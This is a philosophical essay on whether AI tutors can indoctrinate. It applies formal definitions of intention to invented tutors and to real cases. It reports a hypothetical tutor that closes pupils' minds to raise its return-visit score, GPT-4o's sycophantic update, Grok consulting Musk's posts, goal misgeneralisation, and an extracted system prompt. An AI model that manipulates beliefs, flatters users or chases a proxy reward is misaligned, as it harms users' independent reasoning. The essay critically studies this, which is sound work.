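The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute beliefs and aims to a system without looking inside it. His method, which he called the intentional stance, is to predict the system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, does better to suppose that it wants to protect its queen than to work through its code. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

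*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes that line in a discussion of language agents, which are language models that software has equipped with things like memory and the ability to act. In one example, an agent has many conversations during a day, and a party gradually takes shape. Unless the agent has the goal of holding a party, little connects the conversations or explains why the party happened.

Readers of Dennett disagree about how much the stance establishes. Freire and colleagues treat it as a practical method that implies nothing about what the system is like. *AI Wellbeing* groups Dennett with the interpretationists, who think that having beliefs and desires is just behaving in a way that others can interpret as rational. The sentence about believers fits interpretationism better. The difference matters because Snook's test would not be satisfied if a tutor's aims were only a useful fiction,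 but an interpretationist could say that the tutor really has those aims.

Language models also make the stance harder to apply. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the stance is often helpful with these models, but what they appear to believe changes easily with context, and they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. The model inside Tutor A would probably defend a rival account of the nation's founding if another customer asked it to. An interpretationist can reply that the intention belongs to Tutor A, whose standing instructions stay the same, rather than to the model it shares with thousands of other products.

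Even then, Tutor A's behaviour could be described either as protecting the pupils' belief in the official account or as only complying with instructions to reassure doubters and leave out rival accounts. The lessons would be the same either way until something happened that the instructions did not cover. If a pupil asked when the national archive is open, a tutor that was only complying would give the opening hours, while one that was protecting the belief might discourage the visit, as White's imaginary teacher discouraged a boy from looking at atlases.

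Tutor C is easier to interpret. Using the stance, we can predict its answers well by supposing that it believes the drought explanation and aims to be accurate. But a tutor with that belief and that aim would take good evidence about grain policy seriously, so the stance does not support the claim that Tutor C intends to make the student's belief unshakeable.

### Three definitions that can be tested

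The stance leaves a lot to the observer's judgment. Other researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough that it can be calculated or tested. Their definitions rely on a causal model, which describes what affects what and can be used to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would have planted the bomb even if it could not affect Sibella, so he did not intend her death. But the idea fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would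 then plant it even if it could not affect Rufus, and also if it could not affect Sibella, so he would seem to intend neither death.

To solve this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of results that accounts for the action. They hold those results at the values the action would give them and ask whether some alternative would then be at least as good for the agent. If so, the agent intended to affect that set. The agent intended the outcome it expected to be best among those it thought possible. A surgeon whose patient dies during surgery therefore intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

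Whether the definition counts a result as intended depends on which alternative is considered. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is no job, he counts as intending both results, but if it is another job that pays the same and would please his parents instead, he counts as intending only to impress his girlfriend. Similarly, if the alternative to Tutor B's lessons against nuclear power is equally one-sided lessons in favour, which would close just as many minds and bring back just as many pupils, the tutor no longer counts as intending to close minds. Balanced lessons are the fairer comparison, since the tutor stopped giving them and that is what worries people.

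Ashton's definition comes from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and had the result as its aim. The aim may be explicit or implicit. An implicit aim requires only that the agent had an alternative it thought less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends the implicit version by arguing that courts already use this approach, since they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. For example, someone who fires a gun at another person's head cannot credibly deny aiming to harm them.

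The implicit version covers too much. Under it, a person who has a rotten tooth pulled directly intends the pain, because they could have stayed at home, where a painful extraction was less likely. Yet Ashton uses the same patient to illustrate a side effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, summarise Ashton's last condition as requiring that the result benefits the system. That rule would be more plausible, but it is narrower than what Ashton wrote.

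*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work and gives a definition that is easier to state. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

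Under this definition, an agent can intend the means to a goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. Someone can therefore intend to close pupils' minds even if they do so only as a means to something else, like the teacher in White's example who wanted a docile workforce.

Ward and colleagues also limit intention to circumstances where the agent's action makes a difference. Suppose video-recommendation software scores well whenever someone watches, and viewers sometimes fall asleep with a video running. The software cannot make them fall asleep. According to Ward and colleagues, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can still imply that the software intends people to "watch" in their sleep, while their own definition does not.

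### Tests on game-playing agents and GPT-4

An observer can apply a second version of Ward and colleagues' definition without knowing what the system believes or values. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, this is evidence that it intended the outcome.

Ward and colleagues first applied this to experiments that other researchers had run with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing it the coin did not change its behavior, so it did not intend to get the coin, even though its training had rewarded getting it. Another agent had trained on levels with the coin in many places. It changed its route when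 the coin moved, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

They then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the researchers added to the message that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended the user to get medical help. In another test, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. When they also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys first.

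The banana tests show that, on this definition, the source of an aim does not matter. GPT-4 counts as intending the result even though its aim came from an instruction it had just been given. Tutor A's instructions could give it an aim in the same way. To check, one could tell Tutor A that a pupil is already unshakeably convinced of the official account. If Tutor A aimed to close the pupil's mind, it should then stop reassuring them, because that aim would already be met. But its instructions prescribe what to say and leave out, not the state of mind the ministry wants, so it would probably carry on as before. That would suggest that it never adopted the ministry's aim.

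One of Ward and colleagues' cases shows how such a test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Telling Tutor A about a pupil's closed mind could likewise do more than guarantee the outcome, because it might make the tutor treat dogmatism as a problem to correct.

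These demonstrations used a handful of conversations, and Ward and colleagues had to judge for themselves whether an answer had changed in a way that mattered. The results show that the definition can be applied to a language model, but they are weak evidence about what any particular model intends.

### Tutor B's lessons in numbers

Some invented figures show how the definition applies to Tutor B. Suppose it can give either one-sided or balanced lessons on nuclear power, and its score for each pupil is the probability that the pupil returns within the week. Half the pupils close their minds only after a one-sided lesson. Another 10% close their minds after either kind of lesson, and the remaining 40% never do. Pupils with closed minds return with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.5.

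One-sided lessons close the minds of 60% of pupils, so their average score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Balanced lessons close the minds of 10%, so their average score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. A tutor that acts to raise its score will give one-sided lessons.

Now suppose that balanced lessons were also guaranteed to close the minds of the susceptible half. Balanced lessons would then score 0.68, the same as one-sided lessons. The tutor therefore prefers one-sided lessons because they close those pupils' minds, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it intends to close them.

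Under the definition, the tutor does not intend the closed minds of the 10% of pupils whose minds close after any lesson, because its choice makes no difference to them, even though their closed minds raise its score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also implies that Tutor B intends to close minds if balanced lessons are the alternative, but it makes no exception for these pupils.

Tutor B gains nothing from pupils opposing nuclear power in particular, and pupils who were unshakeably in favour might return just as often. It can still fall under Snook's definition, which does not require the teacher to care whether the belief is true or useful. If the figures describe what Tutor B is acting on, it meets the intention test much as a human teacher who closes pupils' minds for money does.

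### When closed minds are a side effect

Suppose instead that pupils return because lessons are easy to read, and that having a closed mind doesn't affect whether they return. One-sided lessons are easier to read, so they still score 0.68, compared with 0.53 for balanced lessons, and they still close the same pupils' minds. The table compares the two cases.

| Lesson | Minds closed | Score if closed minds bring pupils back | Score if easy reading brings pupils back |
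|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 60% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Balanced | 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Balanced, with the susceptible half's minds closed anyway | 60% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Balanced, but as easy to read as one-sided lessons | 10% | 0.53 | 0.68 |

When pupils come back because lessons are easy to read, guaranteeing closed minds leaves the score of balanced lessons at 0.53, while making those lessons easier to read raises it to 0.68. The tutor therefore intends its lessons to be easy to read, and the closed minds are a side effect, as in the example of Alice's car. Yet the pupils have had the same lessons and ended up with the same beliefs as in the original case, so someone sitting in the classroom could not tell the two tutors apart. Feinberg's objection to the intention test applies here too, except that these tutors differ in why their pupils come back.

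Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what an agent aims at, which is close to White's version of the test. Snook's version also covers outcomes the teacher foresees, so it might still apply to the tutor whose pupils return for the easy reading. It would apply only if the system internally represents how one-sided lessons affect pupils' minds and predicts that effect.

The law has a similar category called oblique intent, which covers side effects that the person was almost certain would follow. Ashton (2021) defines it mathematically in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the agent estimates that its probability is above some high threshold, either overall or assuming the agent's plan succeeds. If only the overall probability counted, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance would not obliquely intend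 the deaths on board if the bomb had only a 1.5% chance of going off.

Whether the tutor's side effect passes such a threshold depends on how one describes it. For a pupil about whom the tutor knows nothing, the probability of a closed mind is 0.6, well short of near certainty. It remains 0.6 if the pupil returns, because returning now has nothing to do with closed minds. For a pupil the tutor has identified as susceptible, the probability is 1. In a class of thirty, at least one mind will almost certainly close if pupils respond independently. But balanced lessons would also close at least one mind in such a class with a probability of about 0.96, so describing the side effect this way would count nearly all teaching as indoctrination, as Snook feared.

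Snook did not say how likely an outcome must be to count as foreseen. A human teacher who expected six pupils in ten to end up with closed minds could hardly deny foreseeing it, so Snook's test probably covers more than oblique intent does. The implicit version of Ashton's direct intent covers even more. Balanced lessons were available and less likely to close minds, so under this version a tutor that knew this would directly intend the closed minds, even if pupils came back only because the reading was easy.

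### Whether the tutor acts on a causal model

The figures describe how pupils respond to lessons, but showing that Tutor B intends or foresees anything also requires evidence of what the tutor acts on. Ward and colleagues say their account assumes a system that uses a causal model and acts on it close to optimally even when circumstances change. For their account to apply, Tutor B's model would have to include how lessons affect pupils' minds and how closed minds affect return visits.

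Training may not have given Tutor B anything of the kind. Some systems learn by trial and error which actions score well, without explicitly predicting the results of those actions. Engineers call this model-free learning, and Ashton notes that it has produced superhuman players of several games. Ashton thinks that such systems still plan implicitly, because the score they expect from an action reflects how good the later situations are likely to be. But an expected score need not contain any information about why pupils come back. Tutor B may have learned only that lessons with heroes and villains score well. If so, it closes pupils' minds without intending or foreseeing it, even if they come back because their minds are closed.

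Testing Tutor B's behaviour would not entirely settle the matter. Suppose we guaranteed that the susceptible pupils' minds would close and watched whether Tutor B went back to balanced lessons. A tutor with a fixed habit would carry on with one-sided lessons, like the CoinRun agent that kept going to the end of the level. Retraining it under the new conditions might remove this preference, but the training procedure would have made the adjustment, not the tutor. Even a tutor with the right causal model might carry on, because both kinds of lesson would now score 0.68. Ward and colleagues prove that their two versions agree only for systems that depart from the alternative when doing so earns a strictly higher score.

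The CoinRun agent also shows that a system's aim may differ from its training objective. The developer trained Tutor B to bring pupils back, but this does not show that Tutor B aims to do so. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that a system may never act on an incentive if, for example, it had too little training or data.

There is some evidence that language models represent causes. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts fairly well to a wide range of tasks, and they cite Richens and Everitt's result that a system must have learned an approximate causal model if it stays close to optimal as its environment changes. They concede that it is unclear how far language models fit this description. Carroll and colleagues add that any model of the world a language model has is implicit and hard to access.

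Examining a model's internals is harder than watching its behaviour, but it can provide better evidence. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. The alteration was important because, as Freire and colleagues point out, a model may never use information that researchers can read out of it. Researchers are now doing similar work on goals. In some of the experiments in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), they intervene on a language model and check whether the text it then produces fits a chosen sub-goal.

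In a comparable experiment on Tutor B, researchers would look for an internal representation of whether a pupil is still open to evidence. They could then alter it so that the tutor treated an open-minded pupil as one whose mind had already closed. If the tutor switched to balanced lessons for that pupil, this would be good evidence that it had been trying to close minds. If the representation predicted the effect of one-sided lessons, but altering it did not change the lessons, Tutor B might still foresee the effect without aiming at it. If there were no such representation, the figure of 0.68 would still be correct about the pupils, but it would not show that the tutor intended or foresaw what happened to them.

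## Whether the aims of developers, deployers or operators can count instead

The education ministry wrote in its contract that it wants the founding story put beyond question, so its aim can be known without examining Tutor A's software. If the tutor is only an instrument, like a textbook, the ministry's aim can satisfy the intention test by itself. An author who writes a textbook to put a doctrine beyond question indoctrinates readers through it, even though the book has no intentions.

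White allowed for other people's aims to count when he called some teachers unwitting tools, but he had in mind teachers working under a single indoctrinator. An AI tutor has a developer, a deployer and an operator, who may have different aims or know nothing of one another's plans.

### What each party controls and can foresee

The developer has the most influence over how an AI tutor teaches and usually knows the least about any one classroom. How it trains the model affects how confidently the model writes and how it treats a student who expresses doubt, and the developer can test the model before selling it. But it can mostly foresee only general behavior, such as that the model will leave something out when a customer tells it to.

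The deployer can run trial lessons to test the effects of its standing instructions. The operator may never see those instructions, but its teachers meet the pupils every day. If a teacher gives a class a good book on the rival accounts, the teacher can see thirty pupils dismiss it, which the developer would not find in its usage figures.

Tutor A is the easy case because the ministry had the aim and also got the lessons it ordered. The ministry meets both White's definition and Snook's. The supplier almost certainly foresees the effect of its instructions, so it meets Snook's too. Whether it meets White's depends on what the ministry pays for. If the ministry pays for a tutor that follows the instructions, the supplier would be just as content if every pupil kept an open mind, so it doesn't meet White's. If the ministry surveys pupils and pays a bonus for each one who dismisses the rival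 accounts, the supplier does meet White's, because it is trying to close pupils' minds to earn the bonus.

### When the developer does not know

Tutor A's developer neither wants nor expects the result, so it is not an indoctrinator under either definition. That seems right, but it complicates the easy case, because the ministry has the aim but lacks the skill to carry it out. No ministry official could answer a sceptical twelve-year-old at nine in the evening in words chosen for that child. The tutor can because the developer trained it to do so for customers in general. The developer's role therefore differs from that of a printer who sets a propagandist's pamphlet, who also lacks the aim but adds no arguments of his own.

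The division matters because the ministry's aim counts only if it explains the lessons. Suppose that nearly all the training text about the country repeated the official account, and that the tutor would have dismissed doubts without any instruction to do so. The pupils would end up with the closed minds the ministry wanted, but the ministry's aim would not be the reason. Similarly, we would not say that a man murdered his rival if the rival died of a heart attack while the poison was in the post. One could test for this by comparing the tutor's lessons with and without the ministry's instructions. The more the lessons differ, the stronger the case that the ministry is teaching through the tutor.

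A developer with thousands of customers must also expect that a few of them will use its model to close minds. If this general foresight were enough, the developer would be an indoctrinator under Snook's definition even in cases it knew nothing about. So would stationers, who know that some of their exercise books end up in classrooms that close minds. A more reasonable test is whether the developer foresees the outcome in a particular product. A single complaint from a parent, with the standing instructions attached, could give it that foresight. If it kept supplying the model after that, Snook would have to treat it like the supplier.

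### When the aims conflict

Suppose the developer has trained the model to describe rival accounts whenever a pupil asks, whatever the customer's instructions. The ministry still wants to close its pupils' minds, but they get balanced lessons. Snook holds that an attempt is enough for indoctrination, yet it would be strange to say that the ministry indoctrinates through lessons that defeat its purpose, when it has tried to indoctrinate and failed.

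In the opposite case, a school wants pupils to question everything, but the supplier has quietly written instructions to protect a sponsor's opinions from challenge. The school's good intention does not cancel the supplier's bad one, because the intention test is met if any one of the three parties has the required aim and that aim shapes what pupils hear.

The harder conflicts occur within a single party, since people in the same ministry or company can disagree. Suppose three managers at the supplier hold a separate vote on each of Tutor A's three instructions. Each manager thinks pupils should keep one route to doubt, but they disagree about which one.

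| Proposed instruction | First manager | Second manager | Third manager | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present the official account as settled | For | For | Against | Passes 2–1 |
| Respond to doubts with reassurance | For | Against | For | Passes 2–1 |
| Leave out rival accounts | Against | For | For | Passes 2–1 |

All three instructions pass, and as a result the tutor closes every route. No individual manager wanted that tutor, so if anyone at the supplier chose it, it was the company as a whole.

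### Decisions that belong to a company

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can act intentionally. Peterson sets out French's argument to apply it to schools. A company has a hierarchy, defined roles, and stated policies and procedures, which together make up what French called its Corporate Internal Decision structure. When employees act within that structure, he thought, we can redescribe what they do as something the company does for its own reasons.

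In French's example, three employees of the Gulf Oil Corporation vote on whether it will join a world uranium cartel. Their positions make their votes decisive, and the company expects them to study reports from other staff. One of them may vote yes for private reasons that conflict with established policy. French still counts the result as Gulf Oil's decision, because the vote followed the company's procedure and joining the cartel served its goals. The company can therefore have a reason for joining that did not motivate the people who voted.

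This account explains why the three managers' tutor is the supplier's doing, but it is less clear that the account gives the supplier an aim. Three instructions can together close minds without being an attempt to do so. If some pupils began to doubt the story in the spring, and the supplier responded by tightening the instructions, we would have good reason to say that it aimed to close minds. If the supplier never checked how the tutor affected pupils, the effect could be an accidental result of the managers' votes.

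In a related argument, Larry May held in 1987 that an organisation's structure can lead people to do things they would not have done on their own intentions, and that nobody can fully understand these actions without looking at the structure. He thought it reasonable to attribute an employee's intention to the company when the company's rules had significantly shaped it.

### Peterson's doubt

Schools resemble companies in the ways that matter to French. They have policies, goals and a chain of command, and may dismiss teachers who do not meet their objectives. Peterson imagines a teacher whose textbook claims that American foreign policy benefits working people in Latin America. The teacher wants the class to examine the claim and to look into an American military school that critics accuse of promoting cruelty towards the landless poor there, but a long list of compulsory topics leaves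 no time. The school's requirements then affect how pupils hold the belief as well as what they believe.

Peterson nevertheless doubts that a school's intentions ever replace a teacher's. In another of her examples, a first-grade teacher uses a picture book in which some children have two mothers or two fathers. When a new school policy bans books that show acceptance of homosexuality, she stops using the book for fear of losing her job. French's argument helps to show why she deserves less blame. But although the policy changed what she intended, she still decided to comply, and an action can be intentional without being free.

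This doubt is much weaker when the teacher is software. Peterson's first-grade teacher had an intention that the school could influence. If an AI tutor has no intention, nothing in the lesson itself competes with the company's aim. Her point still holds for the engineer who types the instructions. An engineer who writes "leave out rival accounts" at a manager's request writes that line intentionally, even if the engineer thinks the policy is shameful.

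Manuel Velasquez, whom Peterson cites as Peter Velasquez, objected in 1983 that saying a company intends something is shorthand for saying that certain people in it do. He reasoned that companies have no minds to form intentions or bodies to carry them out. Peterson finds this convincing but thinks it often fails to identify anyone in a school with the relevant intention, because administrators answer to school boards, parents and governments, and no one person creates the setting in which pupils learn.

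Peterson uses American harassment cases as a model. A school district can be liable when harassment is so settled that it amounts to a "custom or usage", even if no single person is to blame for the custom. She infers that a school acts intentionally if its arrangements will probably close pupils' minds and it could have prevented this but did not. So she widens her definition to allow that schools, as well as teachers, can indoctrinate.

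The comparison supports holding schools responsible, but not the claim that they have aims. A district that tolerates a custom may be negligent, but Peterson can call this intention only because she uses "intend" broadly. Velasquez could also reply that failing to find the responsible person does not show that there is a different one. Peterson does not attribute intentions to schools "in a full blown sense". It is still useful, when investigating an organisation, to look at what it habitually permits as well as what its staff say they want. Later accounts of indoctrination address responsibility in cases where nobody aimed to indoctrinate.

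### Published rules as statements of aim

French would look for a company's intentions in its policies, and AI developers publish some of their policies. Askell and colleagues present Claude's constitution as a description of Anthropic's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior", and as the final authority on them. OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revision as a response to models that take more consequential actions and meet situations their instructions do not address.

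Anthropic and OpenAI both make promises about users' independent judgment. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions by reasoning. They let customers restrict what Claude does but not turn it against its users. Human agency is one of the five values in OpenAI's new rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. When OpenAI released an earlier version, it likewise wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted its models to help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

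These aims are nearly the opposite of the one in Snook's test. A company that wants people to reason for themselves cannot consistently want them to hold a belief regardless of the evidence. So if Tutor A ran on either company's model, that company's published rules would be good evidence that it did not share the ministry's aim.

Developers' stated aims would be weaker evidence about the lessons. OpenAI lets its customers direct their own applications within boundaries it sets, and lets users direct the model only within the customers' constraints. In Tutor A the supplier is the customer and the pupil is the user, so the pupil has the least control over the model. Newsroom America describes OpenAI's new guidance on supporting human agency as a set of defaults, and customers could override most of the guidelines in the earlier version. If the same is true of these defaults, a supplier could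 switch off much of what protects the pupil. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its present models do not yet fully reflect the new rules.

Companies also have reasons to publish flattering aims, and their communications staff may be even less reliable witnesses to the company's intentions than Snook's accused teachers are to their own. The constitution is better evidence than a press release because Anthropic uses it in training. But Tutor B's developer could publish the same document and still train for return visits. The developer's measurements and corrections would be better evidence of its aims. If its managers study the return rate every week but have never asked whether pupils can still weigh evidence,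 respect for pupils' judgment does not guide the company. This does not show that it aims to close their minds, since it could be indifferent to whether they are open or closed.

### Whose aim Grok expressed

Two episodes from 2025, neither involving a school, show how hard it can be to trace a chatbot's slant to someone's aim. Both concern Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops and also runs on Musk's social network, X.

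In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. According to Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. xAI then said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at 3:15 a.m., directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process and, xAI said, violated its policies and values.

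So somebody had an aim, but xAI did not say who that was or what they were aiming for. An instruction to give a certain reply shows that its author wanted Grok to say something, but not that the author wanted readers to believe it whatever the evidence. Because the answers echoed opinions that Musk had shared, it is reasonable to ask whether he was involved, but the similarity does not prove that he was.

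On French's account, the change was not xAI's act, because it broke the company's procedure and policy. This is a weakness in the account, because it implies that a company whose rules forbid lawbreaking can never break the law. Following Peterson's harassment cases, we could instead ask what xAI habitually permitted. In February, Grok's instructions had included an order to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had changed them without asking anyone for confirmation. Two such changes in about three months hardly make a custom. But after the first, xAI had good reason to expect another, and it promised extra checks to stop staff changing the instructions without review only after the second.

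The July episode is stranger because nobody seems to have ordered it. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and American immigration. But when another user asked Willison's question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

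Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt, which did not mention Musk but did include an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it produced a long comparison of the arguments. He guessed that Grok had inferred whose opinion to consult from its maker's name, and thought there was a "good chance" that nobody had intended this. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, saying that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

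If that explanation is right, the searches did not carry out any aim of Musk's. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* describes his deliberate efforts to set Grok against what he regards as "woke" orthodoxy in the industry, but he could want a chatbot with that outlook without wanting it to look up his posts. The standing instructions also went against such searches. If the searches expressed any aim, it was Grok's, and it concerned Grok's answers rather than what users would believe afterwards.

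A tutor like Tutor A could come about in the same way. A tutor that has web access and knows the education ministry provides it might consult the minister's speeches before each lesson on the nation's founding, even though no contract required it to. Its lessons could closely match Tutor A's, but the ministry would no longer meet the intention test unless it noticed what the tutor was doing and let it continue.

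xAI did notice, and added a line to Grok's instructions: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". Had it read the reports and changed nothing, it could no longer have called the searches a surprise.

### Testing and the reward for not looking

Peterson objects to Snook that once you tell teachers what their lessons are doing, they foresee an outcome that was previously only foreseeable. The objection also applies to companies, and a developer can find out the effects of its system for itself by running a test.

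Suppose Tutor B's developer tests its nuclear power lessons on 200 pupils. Half get the one-sided lessons that training has made common, and half get balanced ones. Some weeks later, a researcher shows every pupil good evidence in favour of nuclear power. Sixty of the pupils who had one-sided lessons dismiss it without consideration, compared with ten of those who had balanced lessons. About ten of the sixty would probably have dismissed it after either kind of lesson, so the one-sided lessons account for about fifty. This also meets Snook's condition that the closed minds must result from the teaching. If 100,000 pupils use the tutor, the developer should now expect about 50,000 closed minds that balanced lessons would have avoided.

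On Snook's definition, the developer indoctrinates if it releases Tutor B unchanged, but a rival that sells an identical tutor and never ran the test does not. Snook's definition therefore gives a company a reason not to run the test, unlike White's and Peterson's. On White's definition, neither company indoctrinates, since neither is trying to close minds. On Peterson's, both do, provided that the rival ought to have expected the result.

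The companies that examine their models most carefully would be the most exposed to a charge of indoctrination. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Anthropic has committed to being open about the ways Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. If tests like these revealed that a model was closing users' minds, the company that ran them would have foreseen the harm, while a competitor with a worse model and no tests could plead ignorance.

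Snook has a partial answer, since he condemns carrying on after finding the problem. A developer that tests the tutor, finds the problem and repairs it has not indoctrinated anyone by testing. The incentive to stay ignorant then depends on how much the developer would lose by making the repair. For Tutor B that loss could be large, because the developer would lose return visits.

Some companies never consider the question, while others suspect the answer and cancel the test so that nobody can prove they knew. Criminal courts have long treated the second kind of ignorance as knowledge, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. A courier counts as knowing about the drugs in his suitcase if he strongly suspected they were there and took care not to open it. Snook could adopt the same rule and still distinguish the foreseen from the foreseeable, because a company that avoids a test for fear of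 its result already expects that result. His definition would still excuse a company that never considered the question, and someone who thinks it should have done so has moved to Peterson's negligence test. Any legal duties developers may have to test are a separate matter.

A company can also look without knowing, in a sense, because a researcher in the testing team may have the figures for Tutor B while the managers who approve its release have never seen them. French's account helps here because it focuses on how the company makes decisions. If the researcher reported the result through the proper channel to the people responsible for the release, it is reasonable to say that the company foresaw the outcome, even if those people didn't read the report. Managers who arrange the reporting lines so that bad results never reach them are also choosing not to look.

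A company also cannot always choose what it knows. A university could run the same experiment on Tutor B and send the developer the results. Once the results were public, makers of similar tutors would have reason to expect the same effect in their own products, and those who had read the results could hardly claim they had never considered it.

Tutor C's slant is harder to detect by testing. A trial on nuclear power would not show whether its famine lessons were slanted, and a developer cannot run a trial on every event in history, so someone would first have to suspect this topic. The first warning might come from a historian whose daughter used the tutor.

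## Training objectives and the steering they produce without anyone's aim

If a historian discovered that Tutor C's famine lessons were slanted, the developer could truthfully reply that nobody had wanted the slant. Tutor B's developer could say the same about nuclear power. But that developer chose a score, and training adjusted the model to increase it. If that score is an aim, the intention test might apply to Tutor B without any evidence about the model's internal plans or its makers' thoughts.

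### What designers want, what they reward and what they get

What designers want, what training rewards and what the trained system does can all differ. The table shows this for two of the invented tutors and for the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin.

| System | What its designers wanted | What training rewarded | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | A player that collects the coin | Reaching a coin that was always at the far right | Ran to the far right wherever the coin was |
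| Tutor B | A tutor that pupils like enough to keep using | Return visits within the week | Taught one side of the nuclear debate |
| Tutor C | Clear and accurate lessons | Answers that raters judged clear and accurate | Repeated the drought explanation |

Tutor B's designers rewarded something other than what they wanted, and the tutor learned to do it. The CoinRun agent's designers rewarded the behavior they wanted, but on levels where running to the right earned the same reward. Tutor C's designers wanted accuracy and rewarded it, but the tutor picked up a slant from training text that no rater checked on this topic.

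In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Engineers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it.

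OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it could easily miss the problem the new reward had helped create. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

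Training may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and that he pointed to wording that might have encouraged flattery. OpenAI's first remedy was to change the system prompt, which is consistent with his account, but a new prompt can also suppress flattery that the old one did not cause.

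OpenAI did not want its model to flatter users, so White's definition does not apply. Snook's would apply only if the company had expected users to end up with closed minds, and a few testers' unease about tone is far from that expectation. The episode is good evidence of biased output, but OpenAI reported no measurement of what users came to believe.

### Incentive and intent

Carroll and colleagues distinguish a system's incentive to influence people from its intent to do so. They explain incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what.

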